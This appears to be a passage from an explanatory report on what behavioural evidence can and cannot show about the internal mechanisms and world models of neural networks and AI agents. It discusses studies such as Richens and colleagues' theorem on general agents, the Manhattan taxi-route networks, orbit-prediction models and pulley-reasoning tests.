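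Some networks used the Clock algorithm, which adds the angles of the two numbers. Others used the Pizza algorithm, which finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two points. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 2 + 5 and 3 + 4 both make 7, and both midpoints lie in the direction of half past three. For 9 + 10, which also makes 7, the midpoint lies in the opposite direction. So all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network can work out the sum from that line. If two numbers are nearly opposite, their midpoint is close to the centre and doesn't identify the line reliably. The network therefore uses several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each. Fairly small changes in a network's design could determine which algorithm it learned.

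An observer who sees only the final answers cannot tell the two kinds of network apart, but each network also gives a score to every possible answer. In Pizza networks, unlike Clock networks, the score of the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are, so an observer who sees the scores can distinguish the networks without examining their internals. Researchers also disagree about how different the algorithms are. Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that both are versions of a single, more abstract method.

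In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley compared networks with almost identical outputs. Each network draws a picture by taking the position of each pixel and returning its colour or brightness. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers then used standard training to make another network draw the same skull.

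The pictures were practically identical, but altering individual connections had very different effects in the two networks. In the Picbreeder network, changing one connection opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. In the conventionally trained network, similar changes distorted several parts of the picture at once. Kumar and colleagues call the Picbreeder network's representation unified and factored, and the other fractured and entangled.

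The researchers could inspect every pixel of both drawings, so testing the outputs more thoroughly would not have revealed the difference between the networks. That difference could still matter later, because it should be easier to make the Picbreeder skull smile or wink than the other one. Two networks that behave alike now may therefore behave differently after further training. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models also have fractured representations, but two small networks that draw a skull are weak evidence for that.

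### Does predicting people mean thinking like them?

Some researchers go from a match in outputs to a match in mechanism. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, set out the reasoning they find in neuroscience papers:

1. If a model's outputs match human behaviour or brain activity, the model does what humans do.
2. This model's outputs match.
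3. So it does what humans do.

The conclusion follows, but Guest and Martin doubt that anyone believes the opening premise, because researchers don't apply it in reverse. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can lead an image-recognition network to label a panda as a gibbon. By the premise, a network that fails to do what humans do cannot have matched them, but researchers usually say that the network needs some adjustment.

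It is easier to believe that a model that works as people do will match their behaviour. If so, a mismatch is evidence that the model works differently, but a match doesn't prove that it works the same way, because a different mechanism might produce the same behaviour. Treating the match as proof of the mechanism is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. As in the maze, a match can still be evidence for a mechanism if rival mechanisms would probably have failed to produce it. Vorobeva and colleagues object that reasoning with probabilities cannot turn an insufficient reason into a sufficient one, but this objection applies only to treating the match as proof.

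Recent debate has focused on Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in 2025 as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition. They added a small set of connections to Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained those connections on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data, and it still worked after some changes to the tasks. Training also made its internal activity more similar to human brain activity.

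Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that this shows its mechanisms are human-like. Binz and colleagues trained it to predict what people choose, so a good match was likely whatever mechanism the training produced. Its success on changed tasks is evidence against simple memorisation, but memorisation is only one alternative to a human-like mechanism. Da Pelo and colleagues add that a model's activity can resemble brain activity because the model and people receive similar tasks and descriptions.

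Other language models were given information about the two-step task, which is meant to separate planning from habit, but were not trained on it. They predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Models without Centaur's special training could also match brain activity closely, so neither result requires that training. The comparison is weaker evidence about mechanisms, because the other systems were also language models and may work in much the same way as Centaur. A system that clearly worked differently and predicted people equally well would be a stronger counterexample.

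It is also unclear which human mechanism to compare Centaur with, because researchers still disagree about whether people's choices in this task come from a mixture of planning and habit or from misinformed planning. A model that reproduced those choices perfectly would fit both explanations equally well.

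## When does success at many goals guarantee a world model?

Behaviour rarely identifies a single mechanism, but it can show what every mechanism that produces it must have in common. Myhill and Nerode proved a result of this kind about the distinctions a machine has to make. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result about world models. If an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can compute from its choices how its environment responds to its actions. The paper presents this as an answer to Brooks, who argued that intelligent behaviour needs no model of the world. It concludes that there is no "model-free path" to general agents.

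### Goals, depth and failure rates

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent always sees which state it is in. The agent picks one of at least two actions, and the environment moves to a new state with some probability. These probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A complete list of the probabilities would be a perfect world model. Richens and colleagues count any approximation with a known limit on its error as a world model.

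Suppose the maze from the earlier examples has a door that sticks, and it opens 30% of the time when the agent pushes it. The probability *P* of getting from "in front of the door" to "through the door" by pushing is therefore 0.3.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these in sequence, such as "reach the door, push it, be on the other side at the next step, and eventually come back". The number of simple goals in the sequence is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer. If the repair is likely to fail, the robot should look for the engineer, so a robot that reliably makes the better choice must somehow take account of how likely each option is to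 succeed.

The agent receives a goal and always responds to the same goal and history with the same action. It may fall short of the best possible agent by up to a fraction δ, called its failure rate. If the best agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to some depth *n*, although the proof uses only a small number of these goals.

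### Reading a probability from a choice

To find out how often the door opens, the observer gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. The agent can push first and then get through the door at most *k* times in ten tries, or wait first and then get through more than *k* times in ten tries. After the first move, the agent has to keep returning to the door and pushing, so only the first move affects its chance of success, and the right choice depends on *P*.

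| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* | Better opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Wait |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Wait |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Push |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Push |

The better move changes between *k* = 2 and *k* = 3. A perfect agent switches there only if *P* is between about 0.26 and 0.355, so the observer can infer that range from the agent's opening moves, without seeing the door open or looking inside the agent. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives a model of the whole environment. Richens and colleagues therefore infer the environment from an agent's behaviour and goal, whereas other methods infer the goal from its behaviour and a model of the environment.

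An imperfect agent makes the estimate less precise. With δ = 0.1, the agent must still switch between 2 and 3, because the worse option falls more than 10% short of the better one in both rows. With δ = 0.5, it could also switch one step earlier or later, since 38% is more than half of 62% and 35% is more than half of 65%.

In general, the difference between the estimate and the true probability is at most

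√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door and an agent with δ = 0.1, this limit is about 0.22 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. Each try at the door adds two items to the goal, and the opening move adds one, so these depths correspond to 5 and 50 tries. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate, so an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate would give the same limit of 0.07 if it did so for goals up to depth 901.

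The agent may still miss rare events. Suppose the maze has a trapdoor that opens 1% of the time. It will probably never open in 50 tries, so even a perfect agent would make the same choices as if the trapdoor could not open. The observer would estimate the probability of it opening as zero.

### Agents with immediate goals, or only one goal

The theorem does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate goals, meaning goals about the next state. Suppose an agent can push the door or kick it, and it always pushes. If it is optimal, pushing must be at least as likely to work as kicking. But both might work 99% of the time, or both might work 1% of the time, because any choice between equally good actions is optimal. Richens and colleagues used this to prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind put no limits on any particular probability.

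Such an agent still reveals a little, because its choice shows that kicking is no better than pushing. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much an observer can learn from the choices of an agent pursuing a single long-term goal in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. Their agent has no memory and maximizes a reward that depends on which states it visits. The observer starts knowing nothing about the environment. If there are *N* states and *m* actions, learning the best policy gives the observer exactly *N* log₂ *m* bits of information.

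A maze with 16 junctions and four directions at each has 4¹⁶ possible policies. Harwood and colleagues proved that each policy is the best one in an equal share of all possible environments, so learning which is best narrows the environments to one share out of 4¹⁶, which amounts to 32 bits of information. But the probabilities in a full model can take any value between 0 and 1, so no finite number of bits could specify them all exactly. The policy of an agent that is perfect at one goal therefore reflects something about its world, but far less than a full model would. This fits the earlier examples of the steam engine and the fielder, which each involved a single task.

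Harwood and colleagues also find the goals in the original theorem unnatural. For example, few people would want a robot to get through a sticky door at most three times in ten. The theorem needs such goals because they make the agent's choice depend on one probability at a time.

### A test with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents for each amount of random experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps. Each agent built a model from its experience and used it to plan. The researchers then ran a simplified version of the extraction, using only the agents' choices, and compared the results with the true probabilities.

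| Steps of experience | Average error, depth 10 | Average error, depth 50 | Average error, depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals gave better estimates, but the improvement had nearly stopped by depth 100. This is probably because deeper goals let the observer interpret the agent's choices more precisely, but cannot correct the agent's errors. Agents with little experience had poor models, so the observer recovered poor models from them.

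At every depth, the agents failed completely at some of the goals. The theorem guarantees nothing about such agents, but the extraction still worked fairly well when the agents did well on average. That is encouraging, since any real agent will fail at some goals. However, the researchers had built a model into every agent, so they showed only that the method can recover an existing model. They did not test whether agents trained without a model develop one.

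### Randomised agents and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. The observer now needs to know how often the agent makes each first move, and looks for the point where pushing becomes more common than waiting. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices would carry no information about the door. The guarantee is also weaker. For the sticky door, with δ = 0.1 and 50 tries, the limit on the error rises from 0.07 to 0.11.

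Cifuentes also reduced the number of goals the agent has to be good at. 176 different orders of success and failure satisfy "at most 3 of 10", and another 848 satisfy the alternative. Cifuentes instead used goals with only two acceptable sequences, such as a short run of successes or a short run of failures. Faced with the sticky door, a perfect agent should prefer three failures in a row (34%) to a single success (30%), but a single success to four failures in a row (24%). These two choices are enough to place *P* between about 0.28 and 0.32.

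The simpler goals are hard to test in practice, because even the best agent almost never achieves them when the sequences are long. The chance that the door stays shut 50 times in a row is about one in 56 million, so nobody could check by watching whether an agent achieves this goal as often as it should.

The original theorem also assumes that the agent can see its state. Cifuentes proved that the result holds without this assumption, even if every place in the maze looks the same. Because the goal has no time limit, an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the door and push it as often as the goal requires. Wandering therefore works as well as any other method, and success still depends only on the opening move.

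This extension depends on the goals referring to the real states of the maze, which means the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent for which everything looked the same could be optimal whatever the probabilities were, so an observer could not recover those probabilities. Cifuentes points this out and adds that the theorem might also fail if agents were penalised for being slow.

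Goyal and Yadav deal with hidden states differently in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. (A POMDP is an environment that the agent sees only in part.) They assume that an observer can reset the environment and take the agent through the same history repeatedly. If the agent is optimal on a rich enough set of goals, the observer can then recover a model of what the agent is likely to observe next. Recreating a history exactly could take a huge number of attempts, so they also accept histories that leave the agent with roughly the same information. This adds a small error but requires exponentially fewer samples. It seems more reasonable to expect an agent with limited senses to model its future observations than to model states it can never detect.

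### Two older theorems

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator keeps a system's output steady, as Watt's governor does with the speed of an engine. The title is inaccurate. If it were accurate, Richens and colleagues would have had little left to prove.

According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby's theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes the output as predictable as possible always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby treat this fixed rule as a model of the system. But a regulator could follow such a rule by taking the same action in every state. Suppose a room has a heating switch that holds the temperature at 20 degrees whenever it is on, whatever the weather. A regulator that always leaves the switch on would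 do its job perfectly. It would count as a model by Conant and Ashby's definition, although nobody could use it to predict anything about the room or the weather.

Leonard Savage's representation theorem comes closer to recovering a model from behaviour. Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality acts as if they had probabilities and values and always chose the option with the highest expected value. An observer who knew enough of the person's choices could work out the probabilities and the values.

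These probabilities need not be accurate. A man who carries an umbrella across the Sahara every day may be consistent, and an observer might conclude that he thinks rain is likely, but would learn nothing about the weather there. Savage assumed only that the agent's choices are consistent, whereas Richens and colleagues assume that the agent succeeds. An agent that keeps achieving its goals must make choices that fit the real probabilities, so an observer can recover those probabilities from its choices. Richens and colleagues' method can also recover mistaken beliefs if the observer assumes that the agent has a model and does well by that model's standards.

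### Does the agent have to use the model?

Richens and colleagues describe the world model as encoded in the agent's policy. In this report's terms, they proved that it is recoverable. They state that the theorem does not show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

A stored table of the right moves would satisfy the theorem. For the sticky door, the table could list "wait" for *k* = 0, 1 and 2 and "push" for *k* = 3 to 9. An observer could work out from where the entries change that the door opens about 30% of the time. But the agent using the table, like the maze agent with its table of turns, would never predict anything.

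The proof uses so few goals that a table covering only those goals could be quite small. The usual reply to such examples, that the table would be too big to exist, is true of a table for every possible goal. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With ten tries, each combination needs ten entries for the opening move. The agent also needs directions from each state to every other, which add about 400 entries. The whole table would have around 20,400 entries and take up less storage space than a photograph.

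Still, filling in the table correctly would require information about the environment. The theorem's most important result is that an agent can't succeed at all these goals, however it is built or trained, unless it contains enough information to specify the probabilities approximately. A single rule about walls would not be enough. Richens and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of learning how the world works limits how capable a general agent can be, and this follows whether the agent plans or uses the table.

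They also argue that the model must be somewhere in the agent's internal activity, because that activity determines the policy. This is less convincing if it means that someone could find the model by looking at the agent as it works. The extraction compares the agent's responses to many goals, but while the table agent is working on any one of them, its activity might contain only the word "push". So the theorem does not show that the model is encoded in Li and colleagues' stricter sense, which requires that a simple function can read it from the internal states.

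The phrase "model-free path" is also ambiguous. It could mean that engineers train an agent without giving it a separate model, or that the agent chooses its actions without predicting their outcomes, and both remain possible under the theorem. The theorem rules out only an agent that does well at all the required goals but whose choices carry too little information to reconstruct the environment. Failure at these goals wouldn't show that an agent lacks a model, since it may have one and plan badly.

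### How would anyone know that the agent is competent?

The theorem assumes that the agent succeeds at a whole set of goals, but an observer sees only some of its attempts. Suppose the observer tests 300 goals chosen at random and can somehow tell that the agent chose well every time. The observer can then be about 95% confident that the agent chooses badly on fewer than 1% of the goals. If there are 20,000 goals, the agent could still choose badly on nearly 200, and the theorem allows no exceptions. The 20-state experiment suggests that good average performance may be enough, but it tested only agents that planned with a model in one small environment.

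It is also hard to tell whether the agent has chosen well. A success rate of 65% is the best possible when the agent has to get through the sticky door at most three times in ten, but an observer must know how often the door opens to recognise this. If the observer watched a hundred attempts at this goal, they would see a thousand pushes, and counting how often the door opened would give *P* to within about 0.03 without any theorem. So the extraction is not much use for learning about an environment from an agent of unknown ability. It is more useful when the observer already knows the probabilities and wants to find out whether the agent's choices fit them, or has some other reason to trust the agent.

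If the observer wrongly trusts the agent, the extraction will produce a wrong model. Suppose an agent behaves as though the sticky door opened 60% of the time. It will switch from waiting to pushing between *k* = 5 and *k* = 6, and the observer will conclude that *P* is about 0.6. These choices would be perfect in a maze where the door did open 60% of the time. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that whenever an agent falls short on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks competent.

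Lu and colleagues also doubt that real agents can meet the original standard. They proved that if an agent is deterministic, has no memory and is less than optimal, its failure rate can't stay within any fixed limit below 100% at every depth. This might happen because small shortfalls compound. If an agent does one part of a task 99% as well as possible, and a goal requires it to repeat that part 300 times, it will achieve only about 5% of the best possible success rate. Richens and colleagues correctly point out that even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if it can maintain that rate at great enough depth. But among agents without memory, only perfect ones can maintain any such rate at every depth.

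Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent one transition at a time. For each combination of state, action and next state, they use goals whose best possible success rate depends on the probability of that transition. If the agent's choices are consistent with the true probability, the researchers certify that part of its model. In a maze with 625 cells, they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the test. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by nearly the best route, but when told to write on the paper, it often got stuck in loops.

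This is a more realistic picture of an agent's competence, since an agent can know one part of its world well and another badly. But besides the agent's choices, the test requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it from a simulator or records of past behaviour. Lu and colleagues hope to develop a test that uses the agent's behaviour alone.

### What would it do somewhere else?

Even if an agent uses a world model, its past behaviour may not show what it would do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent has a model that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its training environment, and that the agent always chooses what the model predicts will be best. They ask what an observer can predict about the agent's behaviour if the environment changes.

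Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Whether a patient recovers depends on the treatment, the patient's blood pressure and other factors that nobody has measured. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that both fit everything anyone has observed but make different predictions for these patients.

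| | Recover with treatment A | Recover with treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with either model would choose treatment B for the original patients, but with the second model it would switch to treatment A once they took the other drug. The models differ because most of the original patients had poor blood pressure, and the data don't show how those same people would have responded if their blood pressure had been good. An observer who knew every decision the AI had made and what happened to every patient still could not tell which treatment it would choose once the patients took the other drug.

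The model that Richens and colleagues recover has a similar limitation. Suppose an agent pulls a lever, and a lamp and a fan come on together. The recovered model would show that pulling the lever usually turns both on, but not whether the lamp's circuit powers the fan. The agent could pursue any goal in that room without knowing this, until somebody cut the wire to the lamp. Richens and colleagues accept that adapting to such changes requires more knowledge than taking on new goals in the same environment.

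An observer can sometimes rule out a decision, and Bellot and colleagues derive a formula for when this is possible. Ruling one out is easier if the new conditions were already common in training, because the models that fit the data can then differ less. If most of the original patients had had good blood pressure, for example, the observer would have known much more about what the AI would do when all patients had it. Evidence from several environments also narrows the possibilities. But if the AI learns only that something about the patients has changed, and not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

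An observer cannot settle some questions about an agent's model, however much of its behaviour they see in its original environment. One such question is whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of a different group. Bellot and colleagues proved that any behaviour is compatible with a model in which the patient would have done equally well, and also with models in which the patient would have done much better or much worse.

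## What do behavioural tests show about world models in current AI systems?

The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to agents that do well at every goal in a large set. Real AI systems fail at some tasks, so researchers look for inputs on which a system with a world model would probably behave differently from one that relies on shortcuts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) rates the behavioural evidence on world models in language models as "growing" and the evidence on their understanding of language as "extensive".

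A high proportion of correct answers can be weak evidence of a world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

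### A network that learned taxi routes

Vafa and colleagues trained three networks on routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the networks learned to predict the next direction without seeing a street map. The first network learned from the shortest routes between taxi pick-ups and drop-offs. The second learned from routes that were shortest after the researchers had randomly altered street lengths, and the third learned from random walks. All three predicted a legal turn almost 100% of the time, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

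The researchers then ran two more checks based on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which concerns the distinctions a machine has to make. The same-place check uses two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. A taxi can continue in the same ways after either route, so a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. The network counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every turn in that continuation a probability above 1%.

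The different-places check uses routes that end at different intersections. Suppose a taxi can go north, north and then east from one intersection, but can't turn east after going two blocks north from the other. The next turn alone doesn't distinguish the two intersections, since the taxi can go north from both. The network should allow the whole sequence from the first intersection but not from the second.

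| Training routes | Same-place check passed | Distinguishing sequences recognised | Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns | Valid routes, detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 5% | 24% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 100% | 74% |

For the detours, the researchers replaced some of the network's chosen turns with random legal ones. When they replaced just 1% of turns, the shortest-route network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%.

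Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when they could not otherwise explain a route. The map still contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers. For comparison, they drew a second map from correct routes with random errors inserted at the network's own error rate. This map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors by a network with a good map did not seem to explain the false streets. They concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the street map.

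### A good map, badly used

A system can fail such a test because it lacks a model or because it has a good model but uses it badly.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and found a good map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the network's internal activity that the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. A probe also correctly predicted the destination of 89% of moves from intersections left out of the probe's training.

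The network also used this information. The researchers edited its internal activity as if the taxi were at a different corner, one move from its destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the move that would have reached the destination from that corner, which it never did without the edit.

The network made illegal turns mostly because it lost track of the taxi's position. In the rides used to reconstruct the impossible map, the start and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. Some taxis had therefore made 60 moves and were still at least 20 from their destination, which almost never happened in training. In these conditions, the internal signal for the taxi's position weakened, and signals for other intersections interfered with it. The network could then choose a turn that was legal at another intersection but not at the taxi's actual position.

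The comparison with random errors was misleading because it ruled out only errors scattered evenly over all rides, while the network's errors were concentrated in long and unusual ones.

The same-place check is also very strict, because a single mismatch among 30 sampled continuations is enough to fail. A network that made random errors on 2% of continuations would pass only about 55% of the time. When Beckmann and colleagues moved the destinations further away without changing the routes that led to the shared intersection, the pass rate fell from 98% to 17%. They could still read the correct intersection from the network's activity almost every time.

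They also strengthened the correct position signal during the tests. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score on the same-place check rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Losing track of its position therefore explains much of the network's failure on these tests, but strengthening the signal did not fix all of it.

The two networks trained on shortest routes lacked a good map. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% and 17% of intersections to the same standard, so the behavioural tests had correctly ranked the random-walk network above them. But a smaller network trained on random walks made fewer illegal turns than the large one, although its map was no better, so a higher score does not always mean a better map.

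### Language models and hidden grids

Vafa and colleagues also gave language models clues about where three people were sitting. "Ann is in seat 1 and Bob is in seat 2" implies the same seating as "Bob is in seat 2 and Cat is in seat 3", so a model should accept the same further clues after either statement. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but it passed this version of the same-place check only 21% of the time. The other seven models passed it between 8% and 53% of the time.

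A test in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to distinguishing a system that lacks a world model from one that has a world model but doesn't use it. The researchers assigned an unrelated word to each square of a hidden grid and recorded the words along a wandering path through it. They showed a language model this list, followed by several pairs of words whose squares were two apart in the same direction. The language model then had to complete a new pair.

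The researchers could examine the internal states of four models, whose weights are publicly available. As the models read the list, their internal states for words that were neighbours on the grid became more alike, so the models encoded the grid's layout. But on a four-by-four grid they completed only about 40% of the pairs correctly. Some of the models scored above 75% when the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, which means that much of their difficulty came from something other than learning the rule.

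GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy also collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models that Lepori and colleagues tested further made almost no errors when the prompt described the grid. The researchers could not inspect these models' internal states, so they asked the models to describe the structure behind a list of words. Both often mentioned a grid of the right size. But an answer could count as correct without placing any word on the grid, so these answers don't show how often the models had worked out the full layout.

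For models that people can inspect, changing the prompt makes a large difference. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 solved problems before the question, each with its own walk and a new assignment of words to squares. This improved performance in nine models from seven families. In the Qwen models they probed, the grid was about as easy to read from the internal activity with no solved problems as with 32. But removing the grid from that activity harmed performance more when the prompt included solved problems, which suggests that the models relied on it more. If the researchers had tested these models only without examples, they could have concluded that the models had no representation of the grid, when they had one but weren't using it.

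### Predicting orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets because he had found that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. He could use the same law for other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law.

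They trained a network on planets' positions in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then tested the network on a new task with very few examples, so it had to guess the rest of the pattern. A learner's tendency to guess some patterns over others is its inductive bias.

For this test, the researchers made 100 small data sets in which the right answer depended in a simple way on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They trained a separate copy of the network on each set and compared the copies' answers for new cases. If the network had organised what it learned around these quantities, the copies should have treated planets in similar states alike. Instead, the copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

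The researchers also trained the network to predict the size of the gravitational force, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One depended only on *m*₁, which implies that the force on a planet is the same at any distance from the sun. When a much simpler learner received the true masses and positions, the search found Newton's law all five times, so the task was feasible with the right information.

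These results are strong evidence that the network did not apply a single law of gravity everywhere, but it may have modelled something else, such as Kepler's ellipses. Positions can be predicted from these ellipses without calculating forces, so a network that had learned them would do well on the original task and badly on the new one.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, so it could not tell distances accurately, which would make it hard to learn a law that depends on them.

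Liu and colleagues therefore trained networks on continuous coordinates and added noise to make them more robust. These networks fitted ellipses to the orbits. When the researchers also restricted the input to the most recent positions, the networks developed internal representations of Newtonian forces. Fitting an ellipse requires a long stretch of the orbit, but Newton's laws give a close approximation of the next position from the last two. So, as with the Clock and Pizza networks, a network's design can determine which kind of model it learns.

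Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet orbiting the sun, with a number attached to ten of them, and asked it to fill in the rest. They didn't tell the models that the numbers were gravitational forces. Most of the answers were poor. These models were trained on a great deal of physics, so they probably had Newton's law available but failed to recognise that it applied.

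### Counting pulleys

Both passing and failing a test can mean several things. In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) gave language models a task that psychologists use to study how people imagine machines. The models read diagrams of pulley systems, written as drawing code, and estimated each system's mechanical advantage. A system with a mechanical advantage of 4 lets a person lift a weight with a quarter of the force needed to lift it directly.

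The true values ran from 1 to 5, so guessing would be right about 20% of the time. The four models were right on 23% to 26% of trials. But their estimates tended to rise with the true value, and the models mostly ignored irrelevant details such as rope thickness and ceiling height.

The models could have got these results by understanding how the systems worked or just by counting pulleys, because systems with more pulleys usually have a greater mechanical advantage. Robertson and Wolff had added pulleys that only changed the direction of the rope to weaken this connection, but the number of pulleys still predicted the models' estimates best. Once the researchers controlled for the number of pulleys and other features of the diagrams, the true mechanical advantage had a clear positive effect on the estimates only for GPT-4o.

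In the next experiment, the models had to choose between a working system and a random jumble with the same number of pulleys. Counting pulleys could not help them, but they chose the working system 81% of the time. They may have represented how the parts connected, or only noticed that the other diagram looked disordered. So for the final experiment, the researchers drew faulty systems that looked properly connected but transferred no force to the weight. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the only two models still available for testing, averaged 51%, which is about chance.

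Robertson and Wolff infer that the AI models had rough internal models of pulley systems, too inaccurate to follow how force passes through the ropes. The results also fit a system that counts pulleys and detects disorder, though even that would require some representation of where the parts are, if not of how they move. The last experiment doesn't settle the matter, because the AI models could have represented how pulleys work and still failed to reconstruct the arrangement from the code. Robertson and Wolff acknowledge that it is difficult to be certain from outputs alone. The tested models are also several generations old, so newer ones might do much better.

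### Right once and right every time

The best current models get most simple questions right, but not every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

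Many of these questions test visual perception more than knowledge of how the world works, and the set includes only questions that at least one model had already failed. The results still show how errors are distributed. A model that was right 97% of the time and made its errors at random would get 16 answers in a row right about 61% of the time. The actual figure is 86% because the errors cluster on particular questions.

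The models' errors cluster much less on particular skills. A model that could not count objects should fail all four variants of a counting question, but failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the others. When one of the top 12 models made any error in a group of four variants, it usually made errors on only one of them. Kelly and colleagues take this as a sign that the models usually have the ability but apply it unreliably. That is plausible, but some variants may require something that the others don't. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and made few errors on the other three, which suggests a difficulty with that picture or wording more than unreliable use of an ability.

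Inconsistency alone does not show that a system lacks a model. When Kelly and colleagues gave people one version of each question, 91% of individual answers were right. The researchers attributed all the errors to human mistakes, but these mistakes do not show that the people could not count.

Giving a model more time to reason can help show whether it lacks an ability. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score for getting every variant right every time rose from 55% to 97.5% on questions about mathematics and following procedures. The network was the same in both cases, so it had already learned what it needed in training. On questions about images, more reasoning raised the score only from 67% to 70%, perhaps because the network had missed relevant details in the pictures that further reasoning could not supply.

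In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a more familiar question than the one it was asked. For example, some models gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after the researchers had changed its key condition. The same answer would have counted as correct for the original riddle, but it would not have shown whether the model had worked out the solution or remembered it.

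## Do AI systems' accounts of their own reasoning reveal how they work?

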